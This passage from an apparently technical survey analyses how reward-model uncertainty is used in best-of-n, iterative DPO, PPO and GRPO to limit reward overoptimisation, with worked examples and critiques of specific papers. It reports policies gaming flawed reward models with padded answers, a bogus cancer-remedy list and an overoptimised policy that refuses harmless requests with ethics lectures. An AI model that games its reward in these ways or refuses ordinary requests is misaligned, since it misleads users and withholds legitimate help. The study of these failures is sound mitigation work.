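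Yu, Wu and Block object that this method is too conservative because it limits all rare high-scoring responses equally. In the example above, the method has a 28 percent chance of choosing a response that scores 3, whether those responses are excellent or overrated. The ArmoRM result supports the objection. Huang and colleagues also say their method may be too cautious when a reward model already underrates good answers. For one GSM8K problem, they found that ArmoRM's highest-scoring answer was always correct given enough samples, so a more cautious choice could not have improved accuracy.

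It's harder to tell whether caution, which penalises each response separately, works better than pessimism. Yu, Wu and Block tested both on GSM8K and report that caution held up better as n grew, and that combining the two was about as stable as caution alone. But the gains look similar in the original experiments. With a Llama policy of 3 billion parameters and the OASST reward model, pessimism improved on a single response by 5.2 percent. Caution scored 81.1 percent, a relative improvement of at least 5.3 percent over a single response. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different versions of the OASST reward model and different values of n.

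There is little evidence from open-ended writing. Huang and colleagues tested their method on 128 AlpacaEval instructions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but the results were too noisy to distinguish it from best-of-n.

### Penalties from a Bayesian reward model

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues test a penalty based on the reward model's own uncertainty. Before choosing a response, they reduce each response's reward by a multiple of its variance or standard deviation, which they estimate with a Laplace approximation.

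The experiment used the same kind of synthetic labels as in Coste and colleagues' ensemble tests. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the data for a 70-million-parameter reward model, and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. To get results for every n without drawing new responses, the researchers sorted the responses from lowest to highest score. If you pick n of the 12,500 at random, the response in place i has the highest score among them with probability C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(12,500, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold scores, weighted by these probabilities, gives the expected gold score for best-of-n. For the largest n, the estimate for each prompt depends on just a few top responses.

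With the plain reward model, the gold score eventually fell as n grew. Both penalties reduced this decline, and the variance penalty did slightly better at moderate n. An ensemble without a penalty also did much better than a single plain reward model, and adding the Laplace penalty improved it further. This suggests that the penalty has a benefit beyond that of averaging, at least for very small reward models trained on labels from a gold model.

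However, the ensemble's penalty ignores how far apart its members' rewards are. Yang and colleagues add up the members' Laplace variances and divide by the square of the number of members, so four members with a variance of 4 each give a result of 1. This formula is correct only if the members' errors are independent. If four members gave rewards of 1, 3, 5 and 7, each with a very small variance, the penalty would be almost zero.

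Later work on Bayesian reward models builds on this result. For example, *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that infers a distribution over rewards from a few demonstrations.

### Returning none of the candidates

Every method so far returns a response even if all n are bad. A reward model trained on ordinary comparisons can't detect this situation, because its scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, remove the constant by letting annotators reject both responses. Rejection has a fixed reward of 0, and the probability that an annotator chooses response i is

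exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the two rewards are 1 and −0.5, annotators choose the first response 63 percent of the time, the second 14 percent, and neither 23 percent. A positive reward now means the response is acceptable for that prompt.

Even with this reward model, a larger n makes mistakes more likely on hard prompts. Suppose none of a policy's responses to a prompt is acceptable, but each has a 5 percent chance of mistakenly getting a positive score. Best-of-n then accepts a bad response 5 percent of the time with n = 1 and 81 percent with n = 32.

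Rho and Lee therefore raise the acceptance threshold as n grows. They collect scores on prompts where the policy rarely succeeds and let F(r) be the share of scores at or below r. The threshold τ solves F(τ)ⁿ = F(0), which keeps the chance of accepting any response on such prompts the same as for a single response with a threshold of zero. If 97 percent of these scores are at or below zero, fewer than one response in 1,000 passes at n = 32. The system draws responses in batches and stops when one passes. If none does, it can return nothing or send the question to a person.

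The test used a very small policy (270 million parameters) to continue film reviews. A sentiment classifier replaced the annotators, and positive text counted as acceptable. Ordinary best-of-n accepted 104 bad responses at n = 1 and 210 at n = 32. With two batches of 16 and the higher thresholds, the number fell to 63.

The guardrail also seems to have rejected many good responses. The share of accepted responses that were good rose from 88.0 to 94.3 percent. These percentages and the counts of bad responses imply that the number of good responses accepted fell from about 1,540 to about 1,040. Those totals don't fit the 1,000 test prompts that Rho and Lee describe, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong or refer to a different set. But if the percentages are right, the system withheld more than three good responses for every bad one it stopped. That could be worthwhile for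 medical questions, but probably not for film reviews.

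## Does removing or down-weighting uncertain pairs improve iterative DPO?

Iterative DPO has produced better policies when training left out uncertain pairs, but the experiments usually changed the amount of data at the same time. Some of the benefit may come from shorter training or from dropping pairs with close scores. Removing uncertain pairs also often discards the ones the policy would learn most from if their labels were right. Whether to remove them depends mainly on whether someone will relabel them.

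### How a wrong label spreads between rounds

If the reward model ranks the worse response in a pair higher, DPO makes that response more probable. In iterative DPO, the updated policy also generates the next round's responses, so it produces more of whatever the reward model overrates.

Suppose a policy writes padded answers 10 percent of the time, and the reward model always prefers them to better, concise ones. If each round of training doubles the odds of a padded answer, the policy writes them 47 percent of the time after three rounds. Random pairs with one answer of each kind get a wrong label, and their share rises from 18 to 50 percent.

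DPO can also make good responses too rare to sample. Houliston and colleagues point out that it can keep pushing a rejected response down even when that response is already improbable. Suppose a good kind of answer is wrongly rejected and falls from 20 percent of the policy's responses to 1 percent. The chance that four samples include at least one such answer then falls from 59 to 4 percent, so later rounds rarely produce a pair that could correct the mistake, even with a better reward model.

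### Uncertainty about a pair

A label depends only on which of two rewards is higher, so what matters is uncertainty about the gap between them. If the rewards have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and covariance c, the gap has variance s₁² + s₂² − 2c. For a normal distribution with an average gap of m, the chance that the label is wrong is

Φ( −m / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2c) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal number is below z. The covariance can be large, because the arbitrary constant for each prompt moves both rewards together, and so does any error that affects both responses.

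The last column of this table shows how much quality the label loses on average, counting a correct label as no loss:

| Pair | Average gap | Standard deviation of each reward | Correlation | Chance of a wrong label | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1 | 2 | 0 | 36% | 0.70 |
| Shared errors | 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 6% | 0.02 |
| Wide gap | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4% | 0.04 |
| Close call | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 41% | 0.12 |

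A gate that rejects any response with a standard deviation above 1 would keep only the close call, the pair most likely to have a wrong label, and discard two pairs whose labels are right about 95 percent of the time. A filter based on the chance of a wrong label would remove the close call first, but mislabeling that pair does little harm because its two responses are nearly equal. The pair with independent errors is the one most worth removing.

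With an ensemble, a developer can account for the covariance by calculating the gap within each member and taking the standard deviation of those gaps. Methods that combine a separate uncertainty for each response leave the covariance out. One of the penalties that Houliston and colleagues propose uses the formula above without the covariance, which would give the pair with shared errors a 36 percent chance of a wrong label instead of 6 percent. *RewardUQ* calculates each limit of the gap from the top of one response's interval and the bottom of the other's. If the intervals extend one standard deviation either side of the mean, the same pair's gap could be anywhere from −3 to 5, although its true standard deviation is only 0.63.

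### Filtering pairs over three rounds

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*, avoid this problem with an estimator that reads both responses together and gives the probability that the chosen one is better. Their method is called UPO. They started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Zephyr-7B, an open language model, and used 61,000 labelled pairs to train a policy by DPO, a reward model and the estimator. Each round then went as follows:

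1. The policy wrote at least four responses to each of 35,000 prompts.
2. The reward model ranked them, and a simple rule kept pairs with a high-ranked chosen response and a low-ranked rejected one. Six responses give at most 9 such pairs out of 15.
3. The estimator judged each pair ten times with dropout switched on.
4. A random draw that favoured certain pairs kept half of them. The policy trained on these and a sample of the original labelled pairs, about 35,000 pairs in all.

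The uncertainty in step 3 is the information gain, which is the entropy of the average probability minus the average entropy of the ten separate probabilities. If five of the ten are 0.9 and five are 0.1, the gain is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If all ten are 0.5, the gain is zero, so the filter treats the pair as reliable even though the estimator consistently rates it a toss-up.

The gain is also zero if all ten probabilities are 0.1, meaning the estimator consistently rates the reward model's ranking as unlikely to be correct. The selection formula uses only the gain, so this pair is as likely to be selected as one on which the two models' rankings match. The filter is also mild. A pair's chance of selection is proportional to (1 − gain)^μ, so with μ = 1 the most uncertain pair possible is still 31 percent as likely to be selected as a completely certain one.

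AlpacaEval 2.0, the main test, measures how often a policy's answers beat GPT-4's, with a correction for length:

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuned model | 5.84% | 6.18 |
| DPO on the original pairs | 9.12% | 6.79 |
| UPO | 13.04% | 7.02 |
| UPO without the estimator | 10.84% | 6.52 |

Removing the estimator reduced performance more than removing any other part of the method. Without it, though, the policy trained on all the generated pairs, so the amount of data changed too, as it did with Lou and colleagues' filter. Wang and colleagues also describe this comparison as covering the first round, but 13.04 percent is their result for UPO after three rounds, so the filtered policy may have had two extra rounds of training.

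Most of UPO's gain over plain DPO came in the first round. Against the supervised fine-tuned model, plain DPO won 66.4 percent of comparisons, and UPO won 69.9, 71.5 and 70.2 percent after its three rounds. The differences between rounds are small enough to be chance. Wang and colleagues updated only the policy between rounds, according to their appendix, so the reward model and estimator didn't learn from the policy's newer responses. A version of UPO that compares individual reasoning steps raised accuracy on the MATH test from 55.8 to 56.3 percent, which could also be chance.

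Wang and colleagues also measured wrong labels directly on three sets of 200 pairs, treating one response in each pair as known to be better. Selecting pairs by uncertainty left fewer wrong labels than selecting them at random or by the largest reward gap, which suggests that the estimator adds information beyond the gap. But in one set, the better response always came from GPT-4 and the worse from the fine-tuned model, so an estimator could do well by recognising GPT-4's style. They didn't train policies on the pairs selected by the other rules, so it isn't clear how much the cleaner labels improved the policy.

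UPO also changes the DPO loss, giving weight 1 − α to the reward model's label and α to the opposite label. The paper sets α = 1/(P + 1), where P is the pair's probability of selection. Since P is at most 1, α is at least one half. With tens of thousands of pairs, P is tiny and α is almost 1, so this formula would train the policy on the reverse of nearly every label. The policy improved, so the experiments presumably did not use this formula. Setting α to zero lowered the win rate only slightly, to 12.70 percent.

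### Penalties inside the DPO loss

A penalty inside the loss keeps every pair but changes how strongly the policy learns from it. Houliston and colleagues tested the three versions described earlier, which use the difference between the two uncertainties (u⁺ − u⁻), their sum, or a factor of e^(u/T) on each implicit reward. If only one response is uncertain, with u = 2, the sum cuts the pair's initial weight from 0.50 to 0.12 regardless of which response is uncertain, while the difference makes this cut only if it is the chosen one. Multiplying by e^(u/T) with T = 2 makes the initial gradient on the uncertain response 2.7 times as large and leaves the gradient on the other response unchanged.

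The experiment used GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, and one pass through 160,800 human-labelled conversations. Five small reward models supplied the uncertainties. The same five then scored the trained policies' responses to 500 test prompts, with a standard error of about 0.011:

| Source of responses | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuned model | −0.026 |
| Plain DPO | −0.001 |
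| Difference, best setting | 0.021 |
| Sum, best setting | 0.042 |
| Multiplication, best setting | 0.099 |
| Responses that people preferred | 0.306 |

The difference penalty's gain over plain DPO is within the margin of error. The penalty may have had no effect, because the appendix reports the same average standard deviation for chosen and rejected texts, to nine decimal places. These standard deviations were computed from scores that add up to 1 within each pair, which forces them to be equal. If training used them, u⁺ − u⁻ was zero for every pair and the method was the same as plain DPO.

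Multiplication's average score was higher than chance would explain, but that doesn't necessarily mean its answers were better, because the reward models are unreliable. For a prompt asking which herbs can cure cancer, the human-preferred answer, which warned against trying, scored 0.65. One policy's list of remedies, which included a lampshade, scored 3.13.

The labels came from people and the responses from a fixed dataset, so this was also not a test of iterative DPO. The results can't show whether a penalty stops a reward model's errors from building up over several rounds.

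### Weighting pairs by the policy's confidence

In some tasks, a program can label the pairs. *Uncertainty-Aware Iterative Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran the policy's code and database queries and compared its maths answers with known solutions. The rejected response was always one of the policy's failures. The chosen one was either a reference answer or a correct response from the original model or the policy.

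Their method, IUPO, has no reward model, so it measures the policy's uncertainty instead. For each token, it takes the probability of the policy's most likely choice minus that of its second choice, so a high value means the policy is confident. When the value falls below 0.3, IUPO also lowers the values of the next five tokens. For example, a value of 0.2 would give the next four tokens 0.16, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04. In the DPO loss, IUPO then multiplies each token's probability by that token's value.

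The logarithm in the loss turns this multiplication into an addition. If training treats the values as constants, they only shift the reward gap, and the policy learns more from a pair when it was unsure about the chosen response. This is the opposite of Houliston and colleagues' difference penalty. This makes sense because a program has checked the labels, so the policy's uncertainty is a sign that it still has something to learn.

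Averaged over six tests of database queries, code and maths, the scores were:

| Training | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| DPO, one round | 53.9 | 49.8 |
| IUPO, one round | 56.1 | 51.0 |
| IUPO, three rounds | 57.4 | 51.9 |

The paper's headline improvement, 3.6 points for Llama, compares three rounds of IUPO with one round of DPO. After one round each, the difference is 2.2 points for Llama and 1.2 for Mistral. About two-thirds of the Llama difference comes from one coding test, Human Eval. When Li and colleagues remove the confidence weights, the method reduces to plain DPO and gets the same scores as the one-round baseline on both database-query tests. This comparison therefore doesn't show what three rounds of DPO on fresh pairs would have achieved.

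Plain DPO made both models slightly worse even though the labels were correct, so a filter for wrong labels wouldn't have helped. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to pairs of nearly identical responses, for which DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one.

### Does a filter keep only the easy pairs?

The main objection to filtering out uncertain pairs is that the policy often already ranks the remaining pairs correctly. Suppose 95 percent of the pairs a filter keeps are labelled correctly, and the policy already favours the better response by an implicit reward gap of 2. A correct label then has a weight of 0.12 in the gradient, and a wrong one has a weight of 0.88. The average push towards the better response is 0.95 × 0.12 − 0.05 × 0.88, or about 0.07.

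Suppose the policy is undecided about the pairs that the filter removes, so every label has a weight of 0.5. If 70 percent of these labels are correct, the average push is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.20, nearly three times as strong as the push from the kept pairs. The removed pairs would be more useful than the kept ones as long as more than 57 percent of their labels were correct.

This calculation assumes that wrong labels are unrelated to each other. The objection is weaker when the reward model has a consistent bias, such as a preference for padding, because those errors add up instead of cancelling out.

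### When to seek out uncertain pairs

Active learning takes the opposite approach and spends a limited labelling budget on the examples that should teach the model most. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) applied it to DPO, with GPT-4 as the labeller. The full version of the method picks prompts for which the policy's responses vary widely, then picks the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implicit rewards. A large gap means the policy is confident, and the aim is to find pairs on which it is confidently wrong. *CoAct* (2026) instead describes this method's second step as choosing the pairs with the least certain ranking.

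These pairs are valuable once GPT-4 gives them a new label. If the policy confidently favours the wrong response, the label produces a large update that corrects an error the policy would otherwise keep. If the policy was already right, little changes.

Choosing pairs by the gap alone worked about as well as the full version. With 256 labels, a small model that continued film reviews won 82 percent of comparisons with its starting version, compared with 76 percent when pairs were chosen at random. With 768 labels, the lead shrank, with win rates of 90 and 88 percent. On Reddit summaries with 512 labels, the win rates were 60 and 56 percent. The first batch of 128 labels gave no clear advantage because the policy was still identical to its reference, so every implicit reward was zero.

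*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that both adds uncertainty to a response's estimated reward, to get an upper limit, and subtracts it, to get a lower limit. The algorithm picks the prompts with the largest gap between the highest upper limit and the highest lower limit among their responses. For example, if one response to a prompt has an estimated reward of 1 ± 2 and another has 2 ± 0.5, the highest upper limit is 3, from the first response, and the highest lower limit is 1.5, from the second. For each chosen prompt, a labeller compares the response with the highest upper limit to a random alternative. When labelling ends, the algorithm returns the response with the highest lower limit.

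So the response worth 1 ± 2 ranks higher while labels are still being collected, and the response worth 2 ± 0.5 ranks higher afterwards. Mehta and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the final policy's shortfall on its worst prompt shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of labels. Their version for language models estimates uncertainty with dropout, and they report improvements of over 13 percent when labels are scarce.

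Some online methods add an uncertainty bonus to the reward so that the policy tries responses whose scores are uncertain. This can help if people then label those responses and the reward model learns from the labels. If the reward model never changes, the bonus trains the policy to produce the responses whose scores are least reliable.

Whether uncertainty should raise or lower a pair's priority therefore depends on whether a better label will arrive before the policy relies on the old one. Wang and colleagues' experiment had no new labels, so leaving out uncertain pairs was reasonable. A developer with a labelling budget can leave a pair out of the current round, send it to annotators, and train on it in the next round. But the annotator has to be more reliable than the reward model. When Muldrew and colleagues asked for a second verdict on the same 50 pairs, GPT-4 gave the same answer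 more than 90 percent of the time, but GPT-3.5 did so only about 60 percent of the time.

### Separating uncertainty from margin and dataset size

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with a version of Muldrew and colleagues' two-step selection in online DPO, using the same number of labels for both. The tests covered four language models of up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, from a weak reward model to GPT-5. Active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rates, and each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random selection. It used the policy's own confidence, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from reward-model uncertainty, but it does show why a filter needs to beat a random subset of the same size.

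The other controls suggested for Lou and colleagues' filter would be useful here too. These are training on the more uncertain half of the pairs or on the half with the largest reward gaps. For a stricter test, a developer could sort the pairs into narrow bands by reward gap, split each band by uncertainty, and compare the less uncertain halves with the more uncertain ones. This would show whether uncertainty matters apart from the gap. Splitting within each subject as well would stop the filter from removing all the maths pairs.

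To find out whether the removed pairs did harm because their labels were wrong, a developer could train one model on them with their original labels and another with human labels. Every model in these comparisons should train on the same number of pairs for the same number of updates.

Each version also needs several training runs. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random selection lowered its accuracy on standard tests by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9, because some runs collapsed. Active selection raised it by an average of 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Comparing one run of each could have shown a huge difference or none.

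The evaluation should also use something other than the model that labelled the pairs. When the weakest judge labelled the pairs, some of Oh and colleagues' policies won more than 90 percent of comparisons scored by that same judge but lost more than 10 points of accuracy on standard tests.

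## Does penalising uncertain responses improve PPO and other reinforcement learning?

Penalising uncertain responses usually delays overoptimisation in PPO. The evidence that it gives better policies than a well-chosen KL penalty is weaker, because most experiments compare it with plain PPO at a single KL setting. In one experiment that matched how far the policies had moved from their starting point, plain PPO had the higher average score.

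Developers can subtract the reward model's uncertainty from the reward, use it to scale the KL penalty, or use it to shrink a response's advantage in GRPO. They can also leave uncertain responses out of training or have a stronger model re-evaluate them.

### What an uncertainty penalty could add to a KL penalty

PPO's KL term penalises each response by τ · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), which depends only on how much the response's probability has changed during training. If a policy writes a nonsensical answer once in a billion tries, as often as it did before training, the penalty is zero. If the reward model overrates that answer, nothing offsets the inflated score when PPO samples it. Zhai and colleagues point out that the penalty can even be negative if the answer has become rarer.

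The KL term does catch up as the answer becomes common. Going from one in a billion to one in ten multiplies the probability by 100 million, and the logarithm of that is 18.4. With τ = 0.05, the charge is 0.92 points, which an inflated score can easily exceed. A larger τ would resist the bad answer better but would also hold back good ones. This example has three kinds of response:

| Response | Share before training | Score | True quality | Uncertainty |
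|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 9% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Overrated | 1% | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(r/τ), where π₀ is the reference policy's probability, r is the reward-model score and τ is the weight on the KL penalty. With the best τ, about 1.2, the average true quality of its responses is 0.41. Subtracting the uncertainty from r lowers the overrated response's score from 4 to 1 and raises the average to 0.66. It also makes a weaker KL penalty safe. With τ = 0.5, average quality is 1.66 with the subtraction and −0.56 without it.

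All of this gain comes from the overrated response having the highest uncertainty. If the good response were the uncertain one, the same subtraction would remove most of the improvement.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Zhai and colleagues tested their diverse LoRA ensembles on two tasks. The first was summarising Reddit posts, where the policy had 1.3 billion parameters, the reward models started from a 350-million-parameter network, and a 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons. The second was writing assistant replies, where the policy and reward models each had 7 billion parameters and people labelled the comparisons.

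Their penalty is a multiple of u − ū, where u is the response's uncertainty and ū is the average for all responses seen so far in training. If ū is 3 and the multiplier is 1, a response with an uncertainty of 5 loses 2 points and one with an uncertainty of 1 gains 2. The penalty therefore favours familiar responses without lowering every reward.

On the summaries, a policy trained on the ensemble's mean score overoptimised, and its gold score fell. Subtracting the uncertainty prevented this fall, on average over four seeds, although the reward model's own score ended up lower. Both policies used the same kind of ensemble, so the difference can be attributed to the penalty. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty may be too large for good responses that differ only slightly from the training data.

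They also report higher gold scores than standard PPO on both tasks, but the two methods used different reward models. On the assistant data, their ensemble ranked 72.0 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 68.5 percent for the single reward model. The gold model for this task was also trained partly on the same collection of human comparisons as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors.

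Sun and colleagues subtracted PURM's overlap-based uncertainty from the reward. They trained the reward model on half of their preference data and used a second reward model, trained on the other half, as a stand-in for true quality. The policy had 3 billion parameters and the reward models had 8 billion. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's score from the stand-in began to fall after about 1,500 steps. An ensemble of five delayed the fall slightly. PURM delayed it to about step 3,000, and the score reached a higher peak.

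The overoptimised policy had learned to refuse harmless requests. When a user asked how to get clothes for free, it responded with a lecture on ethics, while the policy trained with PURM suggested thrift stores and online communities.

The results depended heavily on the penalty's weight. A weight of 0 gave only a slight improvement over the ordinary reward model, 10 gave the results above, and 100 stopped the policy from learning a stable strategy. The plotted uncertainty stayed between roughly 0.04 and 0.14 during training, so a weight of 10 took about 0.4 to 1.4 points off each reward, while a weight of 100 took off 4 to 14, as much as the rewards were worth.

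PURM's success is surprising, because it can assign low uncertainty to a response whose inflated score is far from the others. It may have worked by discouraging the policy from repeating itself. In PPO, PURM measures uncertainty by how much a response's score overlaps with the scores of up to 10,000 of the policy's earlier responses. If the policy starts to refuse everything, its scores become similar, so the overlap and the penalty both grow. Penalising repetition without an uncertainty estimate would test this explanation.

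### Scaling the KL penalty by uncertainty

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, leave the reward alone and multiply each response's KL charge by its standard deviation σ across an ensemble:

r(x, y) − β · σ(x, y) · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

PPO has no reason to change the policy further once every response to a prompt has the same adjusted reward. If ν is that common value, then

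π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( (r − ν) / (βσ) )

With β = 1, a response that scores 2 points above ν becomes 7.4 times as likely if σ is 1, but 1.6 times as likely if σ is 4. A response 2 points below ν falls to 14 percent of its original probability if σ is 1 and to 61 percent if σ is 4. So an uncertain response stays near its original probability whether it scores well or badly, whereas a subtracted penalty would push it down in both cases. Banerjee and Gopalan's printed solution omits ν, and without ν the policy would depend on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.

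The method can help only if some rewards are much less certain than others. In a simulation with error variances between 3 and 100, it cut the standard deviation of the policy's true reward from 0.13 to 0.04 without changing the average. When the variances ran from 70 to 100, it made little difference.

In the experiment with a language model, GPT-2 continued the openings of film reviews with up to ten tokens. The ensemble was ten output layers on one frozen network of 2 billion parameters. Banerjee and Gopalan trained 40 policies with the scaled penalty and compared them with policies from ordinary PPO, adjusting β so that both groups ended at the same KL divergence from GPT-2. A larger reward model then scored the results:

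| Policy | Mean score | Variance between policies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| PPO with scaled KL penalty | 0.22 | 0.012 |

Banerjee and Gopalan conclude that their method is more stable and less risky. Their theorem, which assumes independent normal errors, shows that a closely related policy is less likely than an ordinary one to end up worse than the starting model. But in their experiment, if the scores are roughly normal, about 39 percent of the policies trained with the scaled penalty would score below GPT-2's 0.19, compared with 27 percent of the ordinary ones. The method does better only at avoiding very bad outcomes, with about 2 percent of its policies scoring below zero, compared with 8 percent for ordinary PPO. Its average improvement was one-fifth as large as ordinary PPO's.

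### Assuming the worst about the whole policy

Subtracting a penalty from every response's reward assumes that the reward model overrates all the responses at once, which may be impossible. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) proposes AdvPO, which instead looks for the single reward function that would be worst for the policy as a whole.

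They start from a linear head, r = θᵀe, where e is the reward model's embedding of the prompt and response. The training data narrow the weights θ to a region around the estimate θ̂:

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ M (θ − θ̂) ≤ b²

The matrix M is large in directions that the training responses cover well, and b sets the size of the region. For a single response, the lowest reward in the region is θ̂ᵀe − b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), so its penalty is much like the uncertainty of the Bayesian linear head. AdvPO replaces e with g, the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of some reference responses, and maximises

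θ̂ᵀg − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

together with the usual KL term. Suppose M is the identity matrix, b is 1, the reference average is zero, and the policy writes two responses equally often, with embeddings (1, 3) and (1, −3). Penalised separately, each loses √10, or about 3.2 points. Their average is (1, 0), so AdvPO's penalty is only 1. If the weight on the second component is wrong, it overrates one response by exactly as much as it underrates the other, so the policy's average reward doesn't change.

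The drawback is that AdvPO penalises an exploit strongly only once it has become fairly common. Suppose 99 percent of responses have the embedding (1, 0) and 1 percent have (0, 10). If each response were penalised separately, the rare kind would lose 10 points, but under AdvPO it loses about 1. The penalty rises to 7.4 if the policy writes this kind 10 percent of the time, and to 9.3 at 20 percent.

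Zhang, Ton and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies and reward models on human comparisons. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people voted when its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. This table gives AdvPO's wins and losses in percent, with ties making up the rest:

| AdvPO's opponent | Assistant replies | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 31 to 20 | 75 to 18 |
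| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 to 25 | 55 to 39 |
| Same uncertainty, subtracted from each response | 36 to 24.5 | 67 to 30 |
| Ensemble of three smaller models, subtracted | 43 to 30.5 | 77 to 20 |
| LoRA ensemble, subtracted | 65.5 to 19 | 84 to 16 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 to 30.5 | 74 to 17 |

Much of the gain on summaries seems to come from the reference responses. Without them, AdvPO lost to the full version by 17 to 74, almost the same margin by which plain PPO lost. The version that subtracts the same uncertainty from each response did better, losing by 30 to 67. When PPO also had reference responses, AdvPO's lead shrank to 55 to 39, which could be chance with only 100 prompts. The results on assistant replies, from 200 prompts, support the worst-case idea more, because AdvPO without references came closest to the full version.

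The way the researchers chose checkpoints also favoured AdvPO. For PPO, they kept the checkpoint with the highest reward-model score, which may well be overoptimised. For AdvPO, they chose one with a high score but without a continuing rise in uncertainty. Using the AdvPO rule for both methods would have shown how much of the benefit comes from knowing when to stop training.

### Leaving responses out of training

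In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) filter the training responses without estimating uncertainty. They noticed that a reward model for code was more reliable when it gave high or low scores than when it gave middling ones. Their method samples several responses to each prompt and ranks them by score. One version trains on the best response half the time and on a random other one the rest. Another trains only on the best and the worst.

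They compared these with PPO on a 6.7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the percentage of programming problems solved:

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one response per prompt | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO, several responses, no filter | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| Best response only | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| Best and random | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| Best and worst | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

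Sampling several responses accounts for 44 percent of the best-and-random version's gain over ordinary PPO on HumanEval, and more than half on the other two tests. The filter itself adds 2.7 points on HumanEval and 3.2 on LeetCode, or about five problems on each test. Training only on the best responses did worst, probably because PPO also needs examples of what to avoid.

The researchers attribute the filter's gain to more reliable rewards, but the filter also helped when the rewards were always right. On two sets of school maths problems, they replaced the reward model with a program that checked the final answer, and the filtered version still beat single-response PPO by 1.7 and 0.4 points. With the reward model, the margins were 2.1 and 2.8 points. Some of the benefit therefore comes from sampling more responses or from clearer contrasts between good and bad ones. In a wider test with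 a Doubao language model, the filter raised logic scores by 2.3 points and instruction-following scores by 1.7, but lowered code scores by 0.2.

*EasyPPO* (2026) demonstrates a further problem with filters in PPO, using responses cut off at the length limit. Developers often drop these responses because their rewards are misleading. When the researchers dropped them from the training of both the policy and the value function, the reward for completed responses rose, but almost all responses were eventually cut off and overall reward stayed low.

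The filter changes what PPO maximises. If C means that a response passes the filter, PPO no longer maximises the average reward but

E[ R | C ] = E[ R · 1(C) ] / P(C)

where 1(C) is 1 for responses that pass and 0 for the rest. Suppose one policy completes 90 percent of its responses with an average reward of 0.7, and another completes 10 percent with an average of 0.8. The filtered objective favours the second policy. If cut-off responses are worth nothing, though, the first policy averages 0.63 and the second 0.08.

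The same reasoning applies to a gate that discards uncertain responses, which is one possible reading of Lou and colleagues' PPO thresholds. The policy can do well on the few responses that pass while most of its output becomes text that the reward model can't score reliably. Dropping uncertain responses from the policy's training but not from the value function's could make this worse. If half the responses pass and average 2, while the other half fail with an inflated average of 6, the value function predicts about 4. The responses that pass then score below that prediction, so PPO makes them less probable.

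### One inflated score in a GRPO group

GRPO has no value function, so a response's advantage depends directly on the other scores in its group. In Pan and colleagues' example of four answers, a long answer with an inflated score of 20 gets an advantage of 1.66, and the good answer gets −0.15. Without the long answer, the good one would have got about 1.2.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation limits the outlier's advantage to √(n − 1) in a group of n responses. For n = 4 the limit is 1.73, so the long answer is already near the maximum. But a larger outlier shrinks the differences between the other responses' advantages. If the long answer scored 200 instead of 20, the other three would all get advantages between about −0.55 and −0.61, and GRPO would treat the good answer almost the same as the worst one.

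Standardising also magnifies small errors when there is no outlier. If four equally good answers get scores of 5.1, 5.0, 5.0 and 4.9, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A difference of a tenth of a point, which could be noise, then changes the policy as much as a ten-point difference would in another group.

The weight that Pan and colleagues use to correct this follows from a standard estimation problem. Suppose the true rewards in a group have mean μ and variance S², and response i's score rᵢ adds independent noise with variance vᵢ. To estimate the true reward, move from the mean towards the score by a fraction w, which gives μ + w(rᵢ − μ). The average squared error is

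(1 − w)² S² + w² vᵢ

The first term is the cost of ignoring real differences and the second is the cost of trusting noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = S² / (S² + vᵢ)

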